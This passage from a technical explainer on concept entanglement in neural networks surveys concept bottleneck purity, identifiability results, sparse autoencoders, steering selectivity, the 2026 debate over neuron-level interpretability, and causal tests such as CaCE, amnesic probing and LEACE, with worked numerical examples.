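This allows for concepts that really do go together. If two labels are correlated, the score penalizes only information beyond that correlation.

They tested the score on two artificial representations of five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept had a random value, between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent and between 0.95 and 1 if it was present. The impure version used the same ranges but divided each into 16 narrow bands, and the choice of band encoded the other four concepts. The pure version scored 0.05 and the impure version 0.23, while several established metrics barely distinguished the two.

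But a score of 0.23 is far too low for a representation that encodes everything. The true labels predict each other with an AUROC of about 0.58, and a perfect decoder of the bands would reach 1. A difference of 0.42 in each of 20 entries gives a score of $\tfrac{2}{5} \times \sqrt{20} \times 0.42 \approx 0.75$. The small network evidently decoded only part of the hidden information, so a low score doesn't prove that a representation is pure.

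A second metric, the niche impurity score, measures how well the representations that seem unrelated to a concept can together predict it. It is less reliable, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that the score moved in the opposite direction to leakage in its tests.

Bottleneck models whose concept values had to lie between 0 and 1 were the purest of the trained models. Models without this limit were less pure, and small concept predictors were less pure than large ones. Concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that used no concept labels. The ranking was similar when the concepts were independent, so the conflict between whitening and correlation can't be the only cause of whitening's impurity.

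Impurity can make interventions harmful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models with similar accuracy, one with limited concept values and one without. Replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones improved the first model's output but made the second model's output much worse. In another experiment, they gave most training pictures a background colour that matched their class. On pictures without this pattern, the model still predicted concepts accurately but predicted the class poorly, even though the true concepts fully determine the class.

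Recent work tries to remove the extra information during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty meant to leave each component with only the information relevant to its own concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information that the concept layer keeps about the input while preserving what it needs for the output. These penalties address purity more than locality. A tail colour inferred from the head contains no more information than one read from the tail. Raman and colleagues also found that the impurity scores didn't distinguish models with high locality leakage from those with low leakage.

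*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) shows that some information about other concepts is useful. When an expert confirms only some of a bird's attributes, the paper's method fills in the rest from the most similar confirmed attributes. This improved accuracy when similarity was based on how often the labels occur together and the expert supplied 20 to 80 per cent of the attributes. It lowered accuracy by up to 10 per cent when similarity was measured between CAVs or between the vectors of a concept embedding model.

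They also tested coloured digits in which each digit always had the same colour. The concept embedding model failed to place 13 per cent of concepts closest to their partners, while CAVs never failed. However, the CAVs match automatically here, as they did for "red" and "triangle" in the strictest version of Elements, and a method that separated digit from colour would do badly on this test. It seems better to predict each concept from its own evidence and handle co-occurrences in a separate step, so that a user can tell an observed tail from an inferred one.

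### When two sets of concepts fit equally well

Concepts are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine the true concepts uniquely, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. If a wrong set of concepts fits the data equally well, more or better training can't recover the right one.

The simplest failure involves two independent Gaussian factors. Let an object's size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and define

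$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The new factors also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$ and they are jointly Gaussian, so they too are independent. Each picture has one description in terms of size and brightness and one in terms of "large and bright" and "large and dark". Both descriptions predict the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues use the same freedom. Any rotation of a whitening matrix is still a whitening matrix, so they use concept labels to choose the rotation.

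If the factors are uniform instead of Gaussian, this rotation turns a square of possible values into a diamond, and the new factors are no longer independent. But a nonlinear change can still produce new factors that are independent and uniform like the originals, even though each depends on both of them. This change converts each uniform factor into a Gaussian one, applies the rotation, and converts the results back. For example, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82).

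Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is always possible. For any two or more independent factors with a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

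An unsupervised method therefore needs further assumptions about both the model and the data, even if the true factors are independent. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without labels.

Labels can distinguish "large" from "large and bright" if the data include some large, dark objects. Without such objects, the labels fit both concepts.

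### Concepts that change different pixels

One way to replace independence is to make an assumption about how concepts affect pictures. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, study a trained encoder whose activations are a linear mixture of the true concept values, $e = Dz$, with $D$ invertible. They look for a matrix $M$ such that

$$Me = PSz,$$

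where $P$ changes the order and $S$ the scale. They give four sets of conditions under which a suitable search can succeed:

| Method | Assumption about the concepts | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | the encoder stores them at right angles and with equal strength |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | independent, at most one Gaussian | none |
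| Disjoint mechanisms (DMA) | any distribution | each concept changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms (IMA) | any distribution | the concepts' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative sizes vary between pictures |

The last two methods also require a "faithful" encoder, one whose output is unaffected by any change in a picture that the concepts can't produce. If $J_f$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives with respect to the pixels, DMA searches for an $M$ such that the rows of $MJ_f$ involve separate pixels.

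A two-pixel image shows why this works. Suppose the first concept controls the first pixel, the second concept controls the second pixel, and the encoder outputs the pixel values unchanged, so that $J_f$ is the identity. Applying the 45-degree rotation from the Gaussian example gives a Jacobian with rows proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both rows involve both pixels, so DMA rules out the rotation regardless of how the concepts are distributed or correlated.

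IMA only requires the rows to be at right angles, and the rotated rows are, so ruling out the rotation takes a second picture where the relative effects differ. If the derivative for the first pixel is 0.5 in that picture, the rotated rows become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Their dot product is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$, so IMA also rules out the rotation.

An analyst can compute the rows of $MJ_f$ for a real network and see how much they overlap. But without already knowing the true concepts, the analyst can't check whether they change separate pixels or whether the encoder is faithful to them. Many concepts clearly don't change separate pixels, since an object's colour and its stripes affect the same ones. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images mostly don't meet these requirements exactly. The masked bird tails suggest that faithfulness can fail too, because a network that infers the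 tail's colour from the head isn't faithful to the tail.

The theory worked on synthetic pictures designed to satisfy it. On more complex pictures with correlated concepts, DMA did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, improving on the original axes by up to 29 per cent. Its alignment scores there ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. For a network trained as a classifier, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the concepts were uncorrelated. With the strongest correlation, DMA scored slightly higher, at 0.44 against 0.41. So DMA can be the better choice for correlated concepts, but these scores are far from the exact recovery that the theorem guarantees.

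### Concepts from filtered datasets

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) assumes varied data instead of restricting how concepts appear in pictures. It represents a picture as $x = F(z)$, where $F$ can be very nonlinear but never gives two different points $z$ the same picture. A simple concept is a vector $a$, and it has value $b$ in the pictures where $a\cdot z = b$. The points $z$ that satisfy this equation form a flat slice through the space, or an affine subspace. A broader concept combines several such equations.

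Besides a general dataset with density $p(z)$, they assume filtered datasets, such as one that favours dark red objects. Filtering is noisy, with Gaussian errors of variance $\sigma^2$, so the filtered density is

$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{-(b - a\cdot z)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing by the general density removes $p(z)$ altogether:

$$\ln \frac{p_C(z)}{p(z)} = -\frac{(b - a\cdot z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

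The best classifier for telling filtered pictures from general ones therefore depends only on the concept's value, even if red objects are usually round. The difference between the means of the two sets would still include roundness.

Recovering $n$ linearly independent concepts requires filters that are diverse enough to distinguish the concepts and select different values. For "red" and "large", four datasets are enough: the general dataset, one that favours dark red objects, one that favours large objects, and one that favours objects that are both pale red and small. The theorem then guarantees that each concept's value can be recovered up to order, scale and a constant shift. Usually $n + 2$ datasets are enough, even if the full space has a thousand dimensions.

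People who filter their own data can check most of the diversity condition, but checking that a filter depends only on the intended concept is harder. For example, if positive examples come from a search engine and negatives from another source, they can differ in lighting, framing and much else, and the classifier will use those differences. The form of the noise is also an assumption.

The theorem is about learning a new representation, so it doesn't guarantee that an existing network contains the concepts in this form. In small synthetic tests with two to four concepts, the learned values explained 94 to 99 per cent of the variance in the true values. Rajendran and colleagues also steered a language model towards truthful answers, but they assumed that the model already represented truth linearly.

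### Matching learned variables to names

A network may separate the factors correctly without showing which variable represents which factor. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) start from an encoder that has already recovered the true factors, up to order and a separate transformation of each. They then use a small labelled dataset to match each concept to one learned variable. They regress each concept on all the variables, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and choose the matching with the largest coefficients.

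In the simplest version, with one coefficient per variable, the proof requires every correlation between two variables to be at most $1/(14a)$ for some $a > 1$. For $d$ concepts with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the matching is then correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of labelled examples is

$$n \geq \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\Big(1 + \sqrt{8\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\Big)}{E^2}, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{24}{7(a-1)},$$

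where $E$ is slightly less than half the size of the smallest true coefficient. With ten concepts, correlations of at most 0.036, coefficients of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of error, this comes to about 2,500 examples.

The correlation limit is easy to check because it involves only the learned variables and needs no labels. It is also very strict. The limit is below 0.07, which means the variables must be nearly independent, and is far below the 0.6 in the worked example. In experiments, the method did much better than the proof guarantees. It still worked with considerably higher correlations, and with one encoder for synthetic time series it matched all ten variables from 20 labelled examples.

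The assumption about the encoder is much harder to meet. Methods that recover true factors usually need extra information, such as how a scene changes over time or which action caused the change, and an ordinary image classifier doesn't have this. Labels allow a partial check of the assumption. With a different encoder on the same time series, the linear method matched every variable correctly once it had 10,000 examples. But the matched variables explained only 28 per cent of the variance in the true factors, so most of the information about each factor was missing from the variable named after it.

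## Are concepts entangled in language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps an activation vector for each one. Every layer adds something to this vector, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Researchers look for concepts in these vectors mainly with linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is the kind of classifier that produces a CAV, fitted to labelled text instead of pictures. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a long list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

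$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{minimize } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. An analyst names the feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts in which it is active.

Probing relies on all five of the strong explainability assumptions. Steering tests the use assumption along one vector, but still assumes that the vector represents only the named concept. An SAE can spread a concept over several features, which relaxes the single-direction assumption, but an analyst who uses only the best feature makes that assumption again. The penalty on $f$ is meant to produce features with one meaning each, but the formula does not guarantee that the meaning is a human concept.

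*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that each type of SAE presupposes a particular arrangement of concepts and may miss concepts arranged differently. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so ReLU SAEs still rely on the original separability assumption. In the earlier square of animals, no such feature could be active for tigers and zebras but not for lions and cows, so the SAE would need a separate feature for each striped animal. A Top-K SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values and works best if concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. SpADE measures the distance from $h$ to a set of learned points and can capture more irregular shapes.

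Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, draw a related distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. For the twelve months that a network arranged in a circle, the first kind of method would look for a few directions that together span the plane of the circle, and the second would look for reference points around its edge.

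### Four concepts in one sentence

Most tests of these methods cover one concept at a time, so they can't detect entanglement. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which every sentence has a known value for each of four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

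They then correlated some concepts in the data used to train the SAEs and probes. To link science with positive sentiment, they included more copies of positive sentences about science. The two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed frozen, so the correlation could affect how the SAEs and probes were fitted but not how the models store the concepts. The test sentences had no such correlation.

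For each concept value, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues took the feature that tracked it best and measured how strongly the two correlated on the test sentences. Probes did much better than SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, though the probes' scores began to fall after 0.5. The best SAEs overall were sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of activation vectors. Their scores held steady even at a nominal correlation of 1.

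That last result needs some caution because the sampling scheme in the paper's appendix keeps sentiment evenly distributed outside science. With four equally common domains, the correlation between the two labels would be only 0.58 even if every science sentence were positive. The highest settings must therefore involve further resampling, or their correlations are weaker than stated.

The next test used a table of importances, showing how much each feature $i$ helps a classifier to predict each concept $j$. Let $P_{ij}$ be concept $j$'s share of feature $i$'s total importance, and $Q_{ij}$ feature $i$'s share of everything that helps to predict concept $j$. Then

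$$\text{disentanglement}_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}, \qquad \text{completeness}_j = 1 + \sum_i Q_{ij}\log Q_{ij},$$

with the base of each logarithm chosen so that the scores run from 0 to 1. A feature that helps with only one concept has a disentanglement of 1, and a concept that depends on only one feature has a completeness of 1.

All the SAEs had high disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to one concept, and low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten of these features to reach its full accuracy. These results seemed to support the one-concept assumption but cast doubt on the single-direction assumption.

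### Steering changes more than its target

Steering gave a much less favourable picture. Mueller and colleagues took the best feature for each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the rest of the model run. Probes on the last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. The selectivity of a feature is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{size of the change in the target}}{\text{total size of the changes in values of the other concepts}}.$$

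If the target is "science", the other domains don't count, because they should become less likely. The table gives the average selectivity for each kind of SAE.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

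These scores make the typical side effect look larger than it is, because the denominator adds up seven to nine unintended changes. With eight, a selectivity of 0.29 means the average unintended change was about 43 per cent as large as the intended one, and a selectivity of 0.84 means it was about 15 per cent as large. Some individual features scored higher, up to 1.29.

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect, so co-occurrence in the SAE's training data can't be the main cause. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier work showing that most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed, since five times the highest activation is well outside the model's normal range. The measurements also came from probes, whose readings can change for reasons other than the concept, as the earlier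 comparison of filters and patterns showed. Unusual activations make this more likely.

The obvious explanation for the side effects would be that the features interfere with one another. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately and then together. They call the features disjoint if the joint effect on a concept is the sum of the separate effects:

$$\Delta(\text{both features}) = \Delta(\text{feature 1}) + \Delta(\text{feature 2})$$

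The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 in every condition. The features didn't interact, yet steering with them still changed several concepts.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Let one feature have the direction (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and let the later layers compute

$$\text{sentiment} = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2, \qquad \text{tense} = 0.5\,h_1 + h_2.$$

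A unit step along the first feature changes sentiment by 1 and tense by 0.5. A unit step along the second changes sentiment by 0.5 and tense by 1, and a step along both changes each concept by 1.5, the sum of the separate effects. The features are perpendicular and perfectly disjoint, but neither is selective. Selectivity depends on the angle between the step and the vectors that later layers use to read the concepts. The step (1, −0.5) combines both features, yet it changes sentiment by 0.75 and does not change tense.

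So an analyst can't establish that two concepts are independent by showing that their features occupy separate subspaces. Mueller and colleagues draw this conclusion and extend it to circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation. They used small models and sentences much simpler than ordinary text, so the size of the side effects may not carry over to larger models, but the conclusion doesn't depend on how large the effects are.

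### Entangled in one direction

Tests of separation can also give different answers depending on which concept comes first. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* gives each concept a subspace instead of a single direction and trains classifiers on two parts of the activations, the subspace and what remains after erasing it. For a concept such as gender, compared with another such as profession, this gives four measures:

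| Measure | What the classifier does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | predicts gender from the gender subspace | high accuracy |
| Leakage | predicts gender from the remainder | low accuracy |
| Purity | predicts profession from the gender subspace | high error rate |
| Interference | predicts profession from the remainder | low error rate |

Gender is disentangled from profession if its subspace has high purity and low interference.

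The experiment used activations from BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on short biographies labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The researchers estimated subspaces for gender and profession, once with logistic regression and once with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Gender was disentangled from profession, as both gender subspaces had nearly ideal purity and interference. But profession was not disentangled from gender, because gender was partly readable from both profession subspaces, and erasing the LEACE profession subspace made gender harder to predict from the remainder.

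The number of dimensions explains much of this. The gender subspace is a line, and a single number can't distinguish 28 professions. The profession subspace can have up to 27 dimensions. If the gender line lies entirely inside it, a classifier can recover gender perfectly from the profession subspace, and erasing that subspace removes gender altogether. Erasing only the gender line leaves 26 of the 27 dimensions, which is probably enough to recognize most professions, so the overlap is hard to detect this way.

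Some of the impurity would remain even in a perfect representation of profession. Suppose women make up 80 per cent of the workers in half the professions and 20 per cent in the rest. The true profession label then predicts gender with 80 per cent accuracy, so a subspace containing only profession would have a purity of 20 per cent rather than the ideal 50. The paper acknowledges that good scores are impossible for concepts that are themselves entangled. The oracle impurity score used for bottleneck models avoids this problem by comparing the result with the accuracy achieved using the true labels.

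A classifier could still recover much of a concept after the subspace found by logistic regression was erased, but almost none of it after erasure with LEACE. Yet each concept could be predicted from either method's subspace as well as from the full activations. BERT therefore seems to store these concepts redundantly, and two analysts could each find a valid "gender subspace" with a different geometry.

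A larger subspace captures more of a concept but also more of neighbouring concepts. Researchers tried to separate speaker identity from the sounds being spoken in HuBERT, a speech model. A 40-dimensional speaker subspace didn't work well for new speakers. A larger one, estimated from 1,172 speakers and with up to 700 dimensions, captured more of the speakers' identities but also more about the sounds.

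### Entanglement by depth

Entanglement also varies from layer to layer. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, enclose a concept's activation vectors in a simple region and count how many vectors without the concept fall inside. The region, called a capsule, is a cone cut off at both ends:

$$\{h : 1 - \cos(h, a) \leq s \ \text{ and } \ n_{\text{low}} \leq \lVert h\rVert \leq n_{\text{high}}\}$$

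The axis $a$ is the average direction of 50 examples, and the cone is just wide enough to contain them all. If $\rho^+$ is the share of new examples with the concept that fall inside and $\rho^-$ the share without it, the disentanglement score is

$$\text{Dis} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^+ + \rho^-}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the capsule doesn't distinguish the two groups, and 1 means it excludes everything else. The last column of the table is roughly calculated from the average scores and the average share of new positive examples inside the capsule, about 94 per cent.

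| Model | Concepts | Dis | Examples without the concept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, image encoder | things visible in photographs | 0.55 | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, image encoder | things visible in photographs | 0.50 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, language model | words or groups of related words | 0.79 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, language model | labelled semantic categories | 0.57 | 72% |

For photographs, the capsules exclude very little. The networks may still distinguish the concepts, since a flat boundary can separate two groups even if both fit inside the same cone. The width of the cone also depends on the most distant of the 50 examples, so one unusual picture can make it much too wide. The scores are more useful for comparing layers than as absolute measures of entanglement.

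By this measure, several image encoders separate concepts much better in their last layers, while concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B generally become more entangled in later layers. Tang and colleagues also followed a CLIP model through training, from the tenth pass over the data onwards. The cones in its final block narrowed from 0.61 to 0.28, while those in earlier blocks widened, so the image encoder seems to learn this late separation.

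The decline in the language model was strongest for concepts defined by particular words. One would expect this, because the model starts with the current word and ends with a prediction of the next one. At "New" in "New York", an early layer mainly has to represent "New", while the last layer has to predict "York". The later layers may therefore be less entangled for concepts that describe the coming text, but these capsules didn't measure such concepts. Tang and colleagues reported layer-by-layer scores for only one language model, so the contrast between images and text may not be general.

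### The case for single neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that language models already contain clean units, the neurons of the MLP block in each layer, and that the field had been wrong to replace them with probes and SAEs. A neuron computes one number from the activation vector, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the activations. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

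Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects this explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to that network's architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

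Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Most of the remaining mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

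Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Gospels. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which is in the tool's name, "John the Ripper", and is the name of the fourth Gospel's author. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions add a lot of noise, so a few of the readings may be wrong.

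Other studies measured how many neurons a model needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many expert blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using short descriptions of neurons, another model could also distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

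inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9 per cent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot to read. In two models with expert blocks, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens between blocks. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

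Some critics think the case for neurons goes well beyond the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University described Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

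The findings of Mueller and colleagues and of Shone and Dunlap mostly don't conflict, and they agree on one important point. Mueller and colleagues found that a feature usually responds to one concept, while a concept is spread over many features. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute unrelated concepts together, but that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. The two studies also use the word "neuron" for different things. Mueller and colleagues found that single neurons separated the concepts worse than SAE features, but their "neurons" were the coordinates of a layer's output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP.

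Cammarata and Mueller and colleagues disagree mainly about what counts as one concept. Cammarata starts with a neuron and looks for a description that covers what it does, including related offshoots. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata doesn't regard that as a problem. Mueller and colleagues choose the concepts in advance. Suppose a neuron is active only for enthusiastic reports of scientific discoveries. It has one clear function in Cammarata's sense, but it combines sentiment with domain, and steering with it would probably change both.

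Neurons that each have a short, accurate description can therefore produce an entangled concept vector when combined. A model might have no neuron for positive sentiment in general, but have one for praise of scientists, one for happy endings in fantasy stories and one for good economic news. An analyst who adds up their output vectors gets a vector for "positive" that also promotes science, fantasy and news. The entanglement appears when the analyst looks for one general concept that the model represents as several narrower ones.

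This also limits what we can conclude from the practical results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that the output vectors of selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do and also detect harmful text, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Matching trained methods is impressive for vectors that need no training, but it doesn't show that they change only the intended concept, since steering with SAE features, which are trained, often changed the wrong ones. An analyst could run the selectivity test on neurons just as well by steering each one and measuring voice, tense, sentiment and domain together.

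## Does finding a concept show that the model uses it?

Finding a concept in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. A TCAV score of 1 doesn't show this either, as the earlier example of a slightly tilted CAV showed. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) give the example of photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A network may learn to recognize bicycles without relying on cars, but many explanation methods would still give "car" as a reason for its answer.

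The diagram shows how this can happen, with arrows pointing from causes to effects. The street is a confounder, a common cause that makes cars and bicycles appear together although neither affects the other.

$$
\begin{array}{ccccccc}
 & & \text{car} & \rightarrow & \text{activation along } u_1 & & \\
 & \nearrow & & & & & \\
\text{street} & & & & & & \\
 & \searrow & & & & & \\
 & & \text{bicycle} & \rightarrow & \text{activation along } u_2 & \rightarrow & \text{output}
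\end{array}
$$

No path of arrows leads from the car to the output. To put numbers on this, take the earlier worked example with a correlation of 0.6 and no noise, and let $c_1$ stand for cars and $c_2$ for bicycles (+1 if present, −1 if not). The activations are $h = c_1u_1 + c_2u_2$, and the output is $u_2\cdot h = c_2$. Four claims about the car then come apart:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
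| The concept can be decoded | read the activations along $u_1$ | true: the value is $c_1$ for every picture |
| The concept goes with the class | count cars | true: they appear in 80% of pictures with a bicycle and 20% of the others |
| The output is sensitive to the concept's vector | take the derivative along the difference of means, $u_1 + 0.6\,u_2$ | true: it is 0.6 everywhere |
| The output changes because the concept changes | remove the car and nothing else | false: the output is still $c_2$ |

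When people say that a model uses a concept, they usually mean the last claim. TCAV tests the third.

### Changing the concept in the input

The most direct test of use is to edit the picture. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $c$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f(x)\mid do(c=1)] - E[f(x)\mid do(c=0)].$$

The notation $do(c=1)$ means that someone adds the concept and leaves everything else alone, instead of selecting pictures that already contain it.

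They first tried this on drawings of a single bar, where they could change the colour exactly. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the network's output, but the TCAV score for colour was 1. The table shows four other versions.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Effect estimated with an image generator | Difference in average output between red and green bars | TCAV score |
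|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

A perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a difference in average output of 0.20 in the first row and 0.98 in the third, so that column reflects the dataset much more than the network.

Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the class and the concept as inputs. They used it to generate pairs of pictures meant to differ only in the concept. The estimates were good for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with a pasted object. In the most skewed version of the photographs, the estimate was 0.65 and the true effect was 0.69. A variant that starts from a real picture did much worse, giving 0.04 for the last row of the table.

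Entanglement weakens this test because the generator learns from the same correlated pictures. Suppose the car has no effect on the model's output, but removing it also removes the bicycle in one picture out of ten. The car then appears to have a tenth of the bicycle's effect. Goyal and colleagues propose checking the generator by confirming that the class itself has a large effect and that a random dummy label has almost none. Their generator passed both checks, but neither involves two correlated concepts, so neither would reveal this problem. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts such as red and green.

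### Erasing the concept from the activations

Another way to test for use is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with grammatical properties in the last layer of BERT. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly.

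| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |

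The last row is the clearest case of a property that a probe can find but the model doesn't need. However, it comes from a test in which BERT could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. We can learn little about grammatical relations from the first row, because the erasure removed almost all of the layer's 768 dimensions.

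Erasure can also make an unused concept look used. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that removes the covariance between the activations and a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. If the concept labels are available, the result for the car is

$$h' = h - \frac{\text{cov}(h, c_1)}{\text{var}(c_1)}\,c_1 = (c_1,\, c_2) - (1,\, 0.6)\,c_1 = (0,\; c_2 - 0.6\,c_1).$$

For a picture with both a car and a bicycle, the erasure lowers the output from 1 to 0.4. It does this by removing part of the bicycle signal and making the output depend on cars for the first time. An analyst would wrongly conclude from the drop that the original network relied on the car.

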